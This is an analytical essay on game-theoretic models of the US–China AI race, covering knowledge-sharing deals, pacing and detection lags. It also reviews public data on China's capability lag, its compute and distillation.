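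The threat of punishment works only if there is a later period in which to carry it out. If both countries knew that the game would end in ten years, neither could punish a defection in the tenth year, so both would defect then. Defecting in the ninth year would therefore carry no further penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal would fail from the start. *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies* (Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis, 2021) proves a result of this kind for players who each observe a changing situation imperfectly and can share what they observe. Nobody shares when the game has a fixed last period, but punishment can sustain sharing when it does not.

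Markov perfect equilibrium rules out grim triggers when the state variables record only capabilities. Under a grim trigger, country 2 keeps publishing if country 1 was honest and closes its research if country 1 cheated, but a Markov strategy must prescribe the same action in both cases if the capabilities are the same.

Maskin and Tirole's definition doesn't let a modeller add a state variable that records whether anyone has cheated. If country 1 ignores the record, the record has no effect on country 2's payoffs, so country 2 can ignore it too. *Learning to Charge More* (2025), which is about firms that set prices, takes a middle course by letting strategies depend on the previous period's actions as well as the current state variables. It points out that one period of memory is enough for a grim trigger. For example, a country that closes its research whenever either country was closed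 last year will stay closed for ever after one defection.

### Sharing in exchange for restraint

Stafford and Trager use a grim trigger to ask whether the country in the lead could persuade the laggard to leave the race by sharing some of its discoveries. Each country has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts some number of units ahead. Every period has four steps:

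1. Each country decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A country that does research makes a discovery with some probability. Separately, it may cause an accident that harms both countries equally.
3. If a discovery takes the most advanced country to an unknown threshold, that country has transformative AI and the race ends. Every advance of the frontier has the same chance of being the one that reaches the threshold.
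4. If the race goes on and one country is ahead, it chooses how much of its extra knowledge to share.

Nobody knows where the threshold is, so the countries don't know which period will be the last, and the deal can't unravel backward from it. Shared knowledge also carries no risk of accidents, because the leader has already tried it out.

Each unit of basic knowledge that only the leader has gives the leader a benefit in every period. Once both countries have it, each gets half of that benefit. In every period after the first country reaches transformative AI, that country receives a prize τ and the other loses κ.

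If the countries ignore each other's past behaviour, they may end up in a perpetual race, in which both do research until one wins. They may instead end up in a limited race, in which a country drops out for good once it falls far enough behind. For some payoffs, neither country does any research.

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older unit of knowledge, which keeps the gap constant. The leader keeps its final discovery, the one that reaches the threshold. If the leader fails to share or the laggard starts doing research, both go back to racing permanently.

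Under the deal, only the laggard slows down. It saves the cost of research but accepts that the leader is certain to win the contest for transformative AI. Both countries avoid the accidents that the laggard would have caused.

### Why the gap may have to be just right

When basic knowledge is worth little, a deal is easiest if the laggard is far behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. A distant laggard either drops out on its own or accepts the deal, and the leader is willing to share knowledge to avoid the laggard's accidents.

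When basic knowledge is worth more, a laggard keeps doing research however far behind it is. A leader with a long lead has little reason to offer it a deal, since the laggard is unlikely to win anyway. The two countries can then keep up a deal only if the gap is small enough to worry the leader but large enough to discourage the laggard, which is called the Goldilocks effect. If basic knowledge is worth more still, they can't keep up a deal at any gap.

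In the main example, the discount factor is 0.95, so a payoff in the next period is worth 0.95 times the same payoff now. Research yields a discovery 40% of the time, and each advance of the frontier has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold. Each unit of knowledge that only the leader has is worth 0.9 per period to the leader. Each country that does research causes expected accident damage of 0.25 to both countries. τ is 1 and κ is 4.

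A laggard with these payoffs never stops doing research. A discovery gives it 0.45 per period forever, a discounted total of 8.55, so each period of research brings an expected gain of 3.4, against a loss of only 1.25 from the research itself and the laggard's own accidents.

The next table shows a country's gain from keeping the deal at each gap, in multiples of the cost of one period's research. A negative gain means that the country would do better to break the deal.

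| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning if it races | Laggard's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 |

Both countries keep the deal only at a gap of 2, and even there the leader is only slightly better off keeping it. At a gap of 1, the laggard breaks the deal because its chance of winning is too good to give up. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader breaks it because it prefers to keep its latest discovery to itself and take the small risk of losing.

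Raising the stakes can make a deal possible. If κ is 1 instead of 4, the laggard accepts at every gap, but the leader always refuses because it no longer fears losing enough to agree. Stafford and Trager identify high stakes as one condition for the Goldilocks effect, along with frequent discoveries, a low chance that any one discovery reaches the threshold, and a moderate value of basic knowledge.

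*Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) finds a different pattern for nuclear weapons. A deal to stop a country's weapons programme is most likely when the programme is rudimentary or close to success, and least likely in between. The patterns differ largely because of the punishment for breaking a deal. A country about to get the bomb can expect an immediate attack if it breaks a late deal, whereas a laggard in Stafford and Trager's model can expect only a renewed race. If Washington or Beijing could credibly threaten force, the range of gaps that allows a deal might be quite different.

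### Why knowledge can work where money fails

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and resume the race. With regular payments, the gap grows while the laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so the leader has less and less reason to keep paying.

Suppose the laggard would give up without any payment once it was 5 units behind. The leader would then stop paying at a gap of 5. The laggard expects this, so it goes back to research at a gap of 4, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying at 3. The same reasoning applies at each smaller gap, so the deal fails from the start. Shared knowledge prevents this because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat keeps the leader paying.

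A deal based on money can sometimes work. If discoveries are rare, even the last stage of payments lasts long enough to satisfy the laggard, and for some payoffs a deal works with money but not with knowledge. Sharing knowledge works better when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off.

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as their historical case. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. The first American and Soviet drafts offered little in return. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Historians disagree about how much that promise mattered, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. The case is therefore reasonable evidence that governments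 will make such a bargain, but weaker evidence that the bargain restrains them.

### When both can slow down

A deal in which only the laggard stops does not slow the leader. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine whether two rivals can both hold back. The players are companies, each choosing a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a constant speed between 0 and 1, and pacing means advancing at that same speed. While the more capable company is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

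A numerical example illustrates the conditions for pacing. Suppose that safety research advances at speed 0.5, and that each extra unit of capability adds 2 to the logarithm of a company's own profit and subtracts 1 from the logarithm of its rival's. Racing instead of pacing adds 0.5 units of capability per unit of time. If both companies race, each one's profit growth rate rises by (2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5. If one races while the other's speed stays the same, the racing company's profit growth rate rises by 2 × 0.5 = 1. Suppose also that the disaster rate does not depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety research.

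| Disaster rate | Markov perfect equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, and two level companies cannot keep pacing |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle range, both companies prefer pacing to racing. At a disaster rate of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing from a level start is worth 0.40 times the initial rate of profit, while racing is worth 0.345 times. But a company that slows down gains little if its rival keeps racing, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

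Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. When safety research moves at a speed of 0.8, the two cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because a company gives up less growth by slowing to that speed. A higher disaster rate also makes pacing easier to sustain, as does greater patience when the risk rises with the distance from safety.

Pacing can be a Markov perfect equilibrium because breaking the deal changes the state variables. A company that rushes ahead opens a gap, and its rival races until it catches up, so neither has to remember who broke the deal. Fudenberg and Koh also test a grim trigger, under which both companies race forever after any deviation. As long as the disaster rate never exceeds the upper cutoff, the trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. Memory therefore doesn't extend the range in which permanent pacing is possible,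 though it can support other arrangements that give both companies higher payoffs.

The players here care only about lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if companies also counted everyone else's losses. Governments would presumably count many of those losses, which should make pacing easier between the United States and China. But a government convinced that the risk is small is in the top row of the table, where no threat by its rival will make it slow down for long.

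### A lead that nobody can see yet

Because a laboratory's best model may be unreleased, Fudenberg and Koh add a version in which capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag. Until then, the capability also earns no profit and creates no risk. A company can race unseen for the whole lag, and by the time its rival responds, it has a lead that the rival can never close.

With the numbers above and a disaster rate of 0.9, the temptation grows with the lag as follows. Pacing is worth 0.40 throughout.

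| Lag | Value of breaking the deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.345 |
| 0.25 | 0.377 |
| 0.61 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.410 |

The companies can keep pacing only if the detection lag is at most about 0.61. A company that races undetected for that long builds a lead of 0.3 and earns about 36% more profit than it would if the two were level. At a disaster rate of 0.6, the lag can be at most about 0.09. Above a rate of 1, pacing holds at any lag, because each company prefers to pace even if the other does not.

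One remedy is to reveal internal progress before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could let in outside evaluators, such as METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks. A rival government would find the evaluators' evidence much harder to accept, since it would have to trust both them and the laboratory.

### When monitoring fails

In the companion paper *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race in which a company that stops can never start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. They show that if this news arrives too slowly, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, even where both companies would stop under perfect monitoring. Each would be willing to stop if the other did, but the first to stop falls behind while its rival, unaware of the stop, keeps racing.

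Trust matters as well as the speed of news. If each company thinks it too likely that its rival will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can do harm because each company loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Very fast news removes this problem, because a company that stops can expect its rival to follow almost at once.

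Information about each other's capabilities can also make countries less restrained. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that countries compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but more if they discover that they are close. An inspection regime between evenly matched countries could therefore make the race worse at first.

Stafford and Trager's deal can sometimes hold even if the laggard can do research in secret. In the extension that allows this, the laggard cannot openly use the results, and an accident would expose it. Some deals collapse, but others survive, for example when transformative AI is many periods away or accidents are likely, because the laggard's chance of winning is then too small to justify secret research.

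In another extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader promises to share one unit of knowledge every few periods, whatever it has found. This can work, but a leader that discovers nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share. The laggard cannot tell this bad luck from cheating, so the deal ends and the laggard goes back to racing.

### What a leader holds back

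Under this deal, the leader shares older units of knowledge and stays ahead by the same amount, so it never has to share its best work. A laggard that receives last year's results is getting what the deal promises, as long as the gap stays constant.

Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can hide its gains only if it does not sell products based on them, which limits the benefit of cheating. That argument is weaker for AI systems that speed up research, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The laggard would see nothing until the lead had grown.

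### Knowledge that nobody can take back

If the deal breaks down, the laggard keeps everything it has received, so it is safer to share in small steps. In the example with a gap of 2, if the leader handed over one extra unit at the start as a sign of good faith, the gap would fall to 1. The laggard would then do better by racing, and the deal would break down.

Sharing too much could also make a cautious laggard reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a laggard that is moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which is about chips that could enforce international agreements, the most stable agreement, other things equal, is the one that least improves the chance of winning for whoever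 breaks it first.

### A pool that others also feed

The leader's offer is worth something only if the laggard cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere. In the example, a laggard too far behind to win gets 0.36 units of knowledge a period from the deal, worth about 3.1. If it races instead, its own research brings it 3.4 and costs 1.25, a net gain of about 2.2. It therefore prefers the deal by about 0.9 a period.

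Suppose other countries, or the leader's own companies, publish some of the same knowledge for anyone to use. The laggard gets that part whether or not it keeps the deal, and can add its own research to it. Once open knowledge covers more than about 30% of what the leader would have shared, even this laggard does better by racing. The leader could offer more, but that would shrink the gap, and a laggard close enough to win also prefers to race.

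Open release is the most serious difficulty in applying the bargain to AI, because nobody can attach conditions to a model that anyone can download. Stafford and Trager argue that limiting the spread of a dangerous technology preserves the value of sharing it in return for restraint. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers of nuclear technology made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. They could do this because there were few of them. If two countries agree to publish everything, neither can offer the other knowledge in return for restraint.

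### The last step

The threat of punishment can enforce a deal only while the betrayed country is still able to punish. In Stafford and Trager's model, the race ends when the leader reaches transformative AI, and the laggard suffers the loss κ from then on and has no further moves. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses the same problem for the United States if it might gain a decisive advantage over every other country. Governments usually keep their word because they will have to deal with other countries again, but a country that no longer needs the others may not care. Governments also change, so even a sincere promise may not bind later leaders.

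A credible promise to treat the loser well would make a deal easier to reach. If the laggard in the example expected to lose only 2 a period from coming second, while the leader still feared a loss of 4, the laggard would accept the deal at a gap of 1, which it now refuses. The leader would still want the deal. Patell and Guest consider ways to make such a promise believable, such as placing assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit if it broke its word. They doubt that any one measure would be enough when the advantage is overwhelming. Making the promise believable is easier if the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible or whether the United States would abuse it.

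Verification may also help least in the final stage of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which either country can deploy AGI early and risk ruin for both. In the model, verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final breakout stage less stable. Each country also deploys earlier than would be best for the two together, because it considers its own ruin but not the equal ruin it would cause its rival.

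## What do the facts about the United States and China say about the parameters?

The worked examples use round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Public data about the United States and China can replace some of them, with varying precision. The gap is the best place to start because several organisations try to measure it.

### How far behind is China?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. The comparison used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the scores. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top model, Claude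 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

This is the calendar lag from the catch-up model. It grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days are time that has passed since. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and on that date China's lag was 52 days. A modeller who takes only one reading can easily be a month off.

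The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry placed GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's cyber index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can write a working exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to break in. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put the same model only about four months behind, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

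Other groups have used other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2026 average on Epoch's general index. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), ran a broad set of tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, including eight private ones whose questions developers cannot see.

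| Yardstick | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Length of task, September 2026 (Mozilla) | 4.4 |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (NIST) | 4 |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI) | 4 to 7 |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 |
| Broad government tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 |
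| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows suggest that some of the apparent catching up comes from practice on known questions. Scores from before and after a change to one index support this. In October, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, three points below the leader. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis then rebuilt its main index so that laboratories could not train on most of the test. After that, in November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the wider gap is due to a new leader, but Kimi's score also fell eight points although the model had not changed.

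A lag measured in months can also hide how much the difference matters in practice. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the American models took full control of the target in 20 on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

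The measurements in the table all show the US ahead, but their estimates of its lead differ by a factor of three, and they leave out unreleased models. After Kimi K3's release, however, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The measurements do not support that title.

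The choice of lag depends on what the position term represents. If a country mainly fears losing a military or intelligence contest, the cyber lag is the right one. For ordinary economic use, the general lag of three or four months fits better.

### What does each country spend, and what does it get?

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, about 7.5 times the roughly $102 billion projected for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so neither total equals u in the models, which includes only investment in new capability.

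Chips are distributed in a similar ratio. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. But companies can also use chips remotely, wherever the chips are located. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total, including rented and smuggled chips, at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, and claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated 4.6 million, about a million of which Chinese companies use remotely, according to the Russian site ServerNews (2026).

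Some of the best evidence about cost comes from Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Epoch counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs to work out how much heat it could remove, and from that how much electricity the site could use. It then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that the site held about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of electricity as Huawei's, so a Chinese site using Huawei's chips would get about 40% of the computing of an American site with the same power supply.

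The cost parameter c can't be determined from these figures alone. In the worked examples, a country that values a unit of capability at V builds V/c units and spends V²/(2c). Suppose u, like spending, differed 7.5-fold between the two countries. There are two extreme ways to explain the difference in u.

| | What differs | Ratio of new capability built, US to China |
|---|---|---|
| Same value, different cost | China's c is 7.5 times as high | 7.5 |
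| Same cost, different value | A unit is worth 2.7 times as much to the US | 2.7 |

Export controls and the Horinger estimate point towards the first row. But American companies also have richer customers and easier access to investors, which raises V, so the truth is probably in between. The cost ratio of 2 in the earlier example of unequal countries is at the low end of the range consistent with the data.

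### How much does each country absorb?

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* has the most detailed data on how Chinese developers use open knowledge. It combines policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, US patents and records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its central test compares the number of forks, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on it, in the five weeks before and after four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the export controls on advanced chips in October 2022, their expansion in October 2023, and a further revision in December 2024.

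Around these events, forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series that the study associates with China and by 0.012 in the American series. The study uses projects unrelated to language models as a comparison to remove changes that affected all of GitHub.

The study's weak point is that it uses the hour of the day to identify Chinese users, counting every fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, hour 17 begins at 1 a.m. in Beijing, early evening in Paris and about midday in New York. The whole European and Indian working day would then count as Chinese, along with the American morning. A burst of worldwide interest in language models would look mostly Chinese, and the comparison with other projects wouldn't correct for this. The data may include one such burst, because DeepSeek released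 its V3 model within five weeks of the December 2024 revision.

The study also found that, after the 2022 controls, China gained on the US in papers about doing more with less computing, such as compressing models or running them on phones. It measured this by the difference in the number of papers, not the share. Since China's AI research was growing quickly, some of that gain would have appeared even if Chinese researchers' interests had not changed.

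Even a perfect count of forks would measure how much open knowledge a country uses, not *a*, its ability to absorb that knowledge. A country whose own research has become more expensive will use more open knowledge without getting any better at absorbing it. Measuring *a* would require comparing the open knowledge available to a country with the resulting rise in its capability.

Yin and Wang (2026) come closer to that in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, though in a much simpler setting. They studied 45,914 entries to 19 programming contests on hard optimisation problems. In the earlier contests, everyone could see and copy the best entry at any time. The later contests kept entries secret for the first two days and then opened them. Over the same interval, open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as secret ones. Within the later contests, new records also became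 more frequent once the secret phase ended.

In closed data-science contests, where entries are secret, the current record holder kept improving at nearly the same rate, while everyone else's chances of setting a record dropped steeply. In Yin and Wang's model, the holder's rate is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of attempts, and the others' rate is inversely proportional to the number itself. Between the 100th and the 10,000th attempt, the holder's rate halves and the others' falls to a hundredth of what it was.

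The contests support the common pool's premise that shared work moves the frontier faster, and they suggest that secrecy protects a leader more as a race goes on. But they are a poor guide to the size of the parameter *a* in AI, because any contestant could run the winning program on an ordinary computer, whereas a laboratory that downloads a frontier model needs a great deal of hardware to improve on it. The organisers also changed the rules between contests instead of assigning them at random, and a record can be a tiny improvement.

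Hardware limits which open models a country can run, even if it trains none itself. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scores 23 below. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more accelerators. A country's a therefore depends partly on how many chips it has, which ties a to the cost of investment. Chip controls that raise c probably lower a too, though the worked examples change only one of the two at a time.

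### What does each country publish?

A rough measure of a country's openness is how long its best models stay closed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days after it began to sell access. In early December, the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which had reached a level that Claude Fable 5 passed 177 days earlier. By this measure, the delay is about two weeks for China and about six months for the US. ByteDance and other Chinese companies also have closed models, so China's true delay may be longer.

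China's best open model is about three months ahead of America's, which is a puzzle for the catch-up form. A Chinese laboratory can gain little general capability by downloading American weights, so published weights can't be what keeps China close to the American frontier today, though they may have done so when Meta's Llama models led the field. Chinese laboratories must be learning from American papers and code, from the outputs of closed models, or through leaks and hiring, or else doing most of the work themselves. In the gap equation, a·s₁ is small for weights, and the leakage rate b or China's own u has to be larger.

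Hiring is probably a minor channel. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. It found that 87 of them still did in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for researchers to test ideas.

Even a published model is only partly open. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, and none included the recipe for its training data. Companies also decide how to release a model based on its risk. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety tests and at first gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A single value of s for a whole country cannot represent a choice made for one model at one time.

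Both governments favour open models, at least in their stated policy. China's 14th Five-Year Plan encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software and data. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on the world to "encourage open-source development and openness". The containment study finds three aims in the Chinese documents: a larger community of developers, influence over technical standards, and less dependence on foreign technology. In the model, all three are part of β, the direct benefit of publishing. In the US, the Department of Energy has started a programme of open models for science.

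Beijing reportedly planned to restrict China's best models, but Moonshot still published its strongest one in November. Even so, a modeller should not treat China's s as fixed, because China's threshold for publishing rises as its models get closer to the frontier.

The evidence that β exists is stronger than the evidence about its size. From late 2023 to March 2026, about 70% of the new models that developers derived from existing ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen, while the share based on Llama fell from about 40% to 10%, according to ATOM project figures reported by Technically. But *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* finds that outside developers improve small models a good deal and large ones much less. The part of β that comes back as frontier capability is therefore probably small, and most of the benefit must come from influence, customers or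 recruits.

### How fast does capability age?

The examples assume that capability loses 20% of its value a year, but prices suggest a much faster rate. According to the Stanford AI Index, the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. That is about 95% a year. If the value of a given capability fell as quickly, the depreciation rate δ would be about 3 in continuous time, not 0.2.

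A country can still get a lot of use out of a capability after its price has fallen, so δ = 3 is best read as an upper limit, for a company that sells access. The choice of δ affects how much the discount rate matters. With δ = 0.2, raising the discount rate from 5% to 30% doubles r + δ and halves the value of a unit of capability. With δ = 3, the same change lowers the value by only about 8%. Nobody has measured either government's discount rate, but measuring it is unnecessary if capability depreciates very quickly.

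### How much does each country mind being behind?

The parameters θ and q cannot be observed directly, so a modeller has to infer them from what governments do and say. The two countries' spending is a poor clue. In the linear example, a closed country invests (b + θ)/(c(r + δ)), so a country with b = 1 and θ = 1 invests exactly as much as one with b = 2 and θ = 0. Investment can therefore be the same whether investors expect large profits or the government fears its rival.

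Openness is poor evidence about θ, even though the threshold for publishing depends on θ and not on b. In the United States, companies decide what to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic may keep their models closed to protect revenue, whether or not Washington cares about its position. China's openness is no more informative, because a country that is behind risks little by publishing, however much it cares about its position.

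The clearest evidence is a policy that would make no sense without rivalry. If a government accepts a cost of F a year to its own economy only to keep its rival's capability lower by y units, its θ must be at least F/y. American chip controls fit this description because they stop American companies from making profitable sales. Licensing rules for the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China, led to a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. So the American government's θ is above zero. To calculate the lower bound, a modeller would also need y, the amount by which the controls have reduced China's capability, which depends on how far Chinese companies have replaced the missing chips. F/y is also a less reliable guide to the cost officials would accept, because the cost fell on Nvidia and not on the officials who made the rule.

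The shape of the position term is just as uncertain. The quadratic form needs a desired lead, m. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks American policy implies that a larger lead is always better. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has likewise written that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so they have room to slow down.

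If that is how Washington thinks, the linear term describes it better than the quadratic one. Under the quadratic term, a country that wanted a nine-month lead would ease off as it approached nine months. A country with a linear term would race as hard at a lead of two years as at two months, so if it planned to get ahead first and slow down later, it would never slow down.

In December 2025, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI computing at 10% of the American level, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China is at about 14% by Epoch's count of where chips have landed, but at about 6%, already below the cap, by the Institute for Progress's estimate that the US has 16 times as much computing for training. The cap also applies only to computing, which is an input, so the capability gap under it could be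 three months or a year.

Official statements are even weaker evidence, because a government has reason to sound alarmed when it wants money for its laboratories and cooperative when it wants foreign customers.

### Several explanations for the same gap

The US has many times more computing power than China, but its lead in AI is only a few months. Different parameter values can produce these same data, so the data cannot show which values are right. Economists call this an identification problem.

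The Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times as much training compute should give the US a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about 6.5 months, and the institute attributes the missing half mostly to distillation of American models. If every doubling of compute adds the same number of months, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each adds 3.25 months. A 6.5-month lead then corresponds to two doublings, or a fourfold advantage. Distillation could account for the remaining factor of four, but so could Chinese methods that get four times as much out of each chip, or an error of that size in the estimates of China's compute, which ChinaTalk trusts only to within a factor of ten.

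The catch-up model has the same problem. With constant research speeds, the lag settles at (1 − x)/a months, where x is the follower's own research speed as a share of the leader's, so one observed lag can't determine both x and a. Each row of the next table fits a lag of 6.5 months, and the last three columns show what would happen if something changed.

| Follower's own research, as a share of the leader's speed | Share of the gap closed per month | Lag if diffusion falls by a fifth | Lag if the follower's own research falls by a fifth | Time to catch up if the leader stopped |
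|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.3% | 8.1 months | 6.8 months | 13.1 months |
| 50% | 7.7% | 8.1 months | 7.8 months | 9.0 months |
| 90% | 1.5% | 8.1 months | 18.2 months | 6.8 months |

Slowing diffusion by a fifth adds about 1.6 months in every row. Cutting the follower's own research by a fifth adds almost nothing in the first row and nearly a year in the third. Chip controls could therefore be close to useless or very effective, even with the same gap on the same date. *Agreements Have a Clock* has a catch-up time twice as long as the lag, which puts it close to the first row.

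At least four explanations for a small gap are consistent with the public evidence, and they call for different policies.

If China absorbs a lot from published American research, the US could slow it by publishing less, though this would also hurt American researchers who use the same papers. Secrecy would do little if Chinese laboratories are simply more efficient. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on a weaker Nvidia chip that complied with US chip controls, so the controls may even have encouraged this efficiency. The evidence from research papers fits the efficiency explanation, subject to the reservation above about counting papers.

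If Chinese models owe most of their capability to distillation, the useful measures are limits on who can query the best models and on how much of their reasoning those models display. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that distilled models matched the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied that this was no longer always true, citing GLM 5.1's hacking skills. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to that model's success but explained nothing close to all of it. Kimi K3 was very large, and its early score on Epoch's general index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend. China has rejected the accusation of malicious distillation.

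Finally, the two countries may have different goals. Chinese companies may put their limited computing into models that are cheap to run and do well on familiar tests. That would make the gap look small on a general index and large in a simulated cyberattack, and both patterns appear in the data. If so, policy isn't needed to explain the small gap, and g measured on a general index is the wrong state variable for a government that cares about security.

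Recent events may help to separate these explanations. In autumn 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai reportedly postponed its releases as a result. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with similar obstacles. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to nine months. Because both changes came in the same season, a wider gap alone would not show which one had caused it. But Z.ai has depended on rented Nvidia chips, while DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's. If companies that rented abroad fell behind and the others did not, that would point to the follower's own research. If all of them slipped about equally, distillation would be the more likely explanation.
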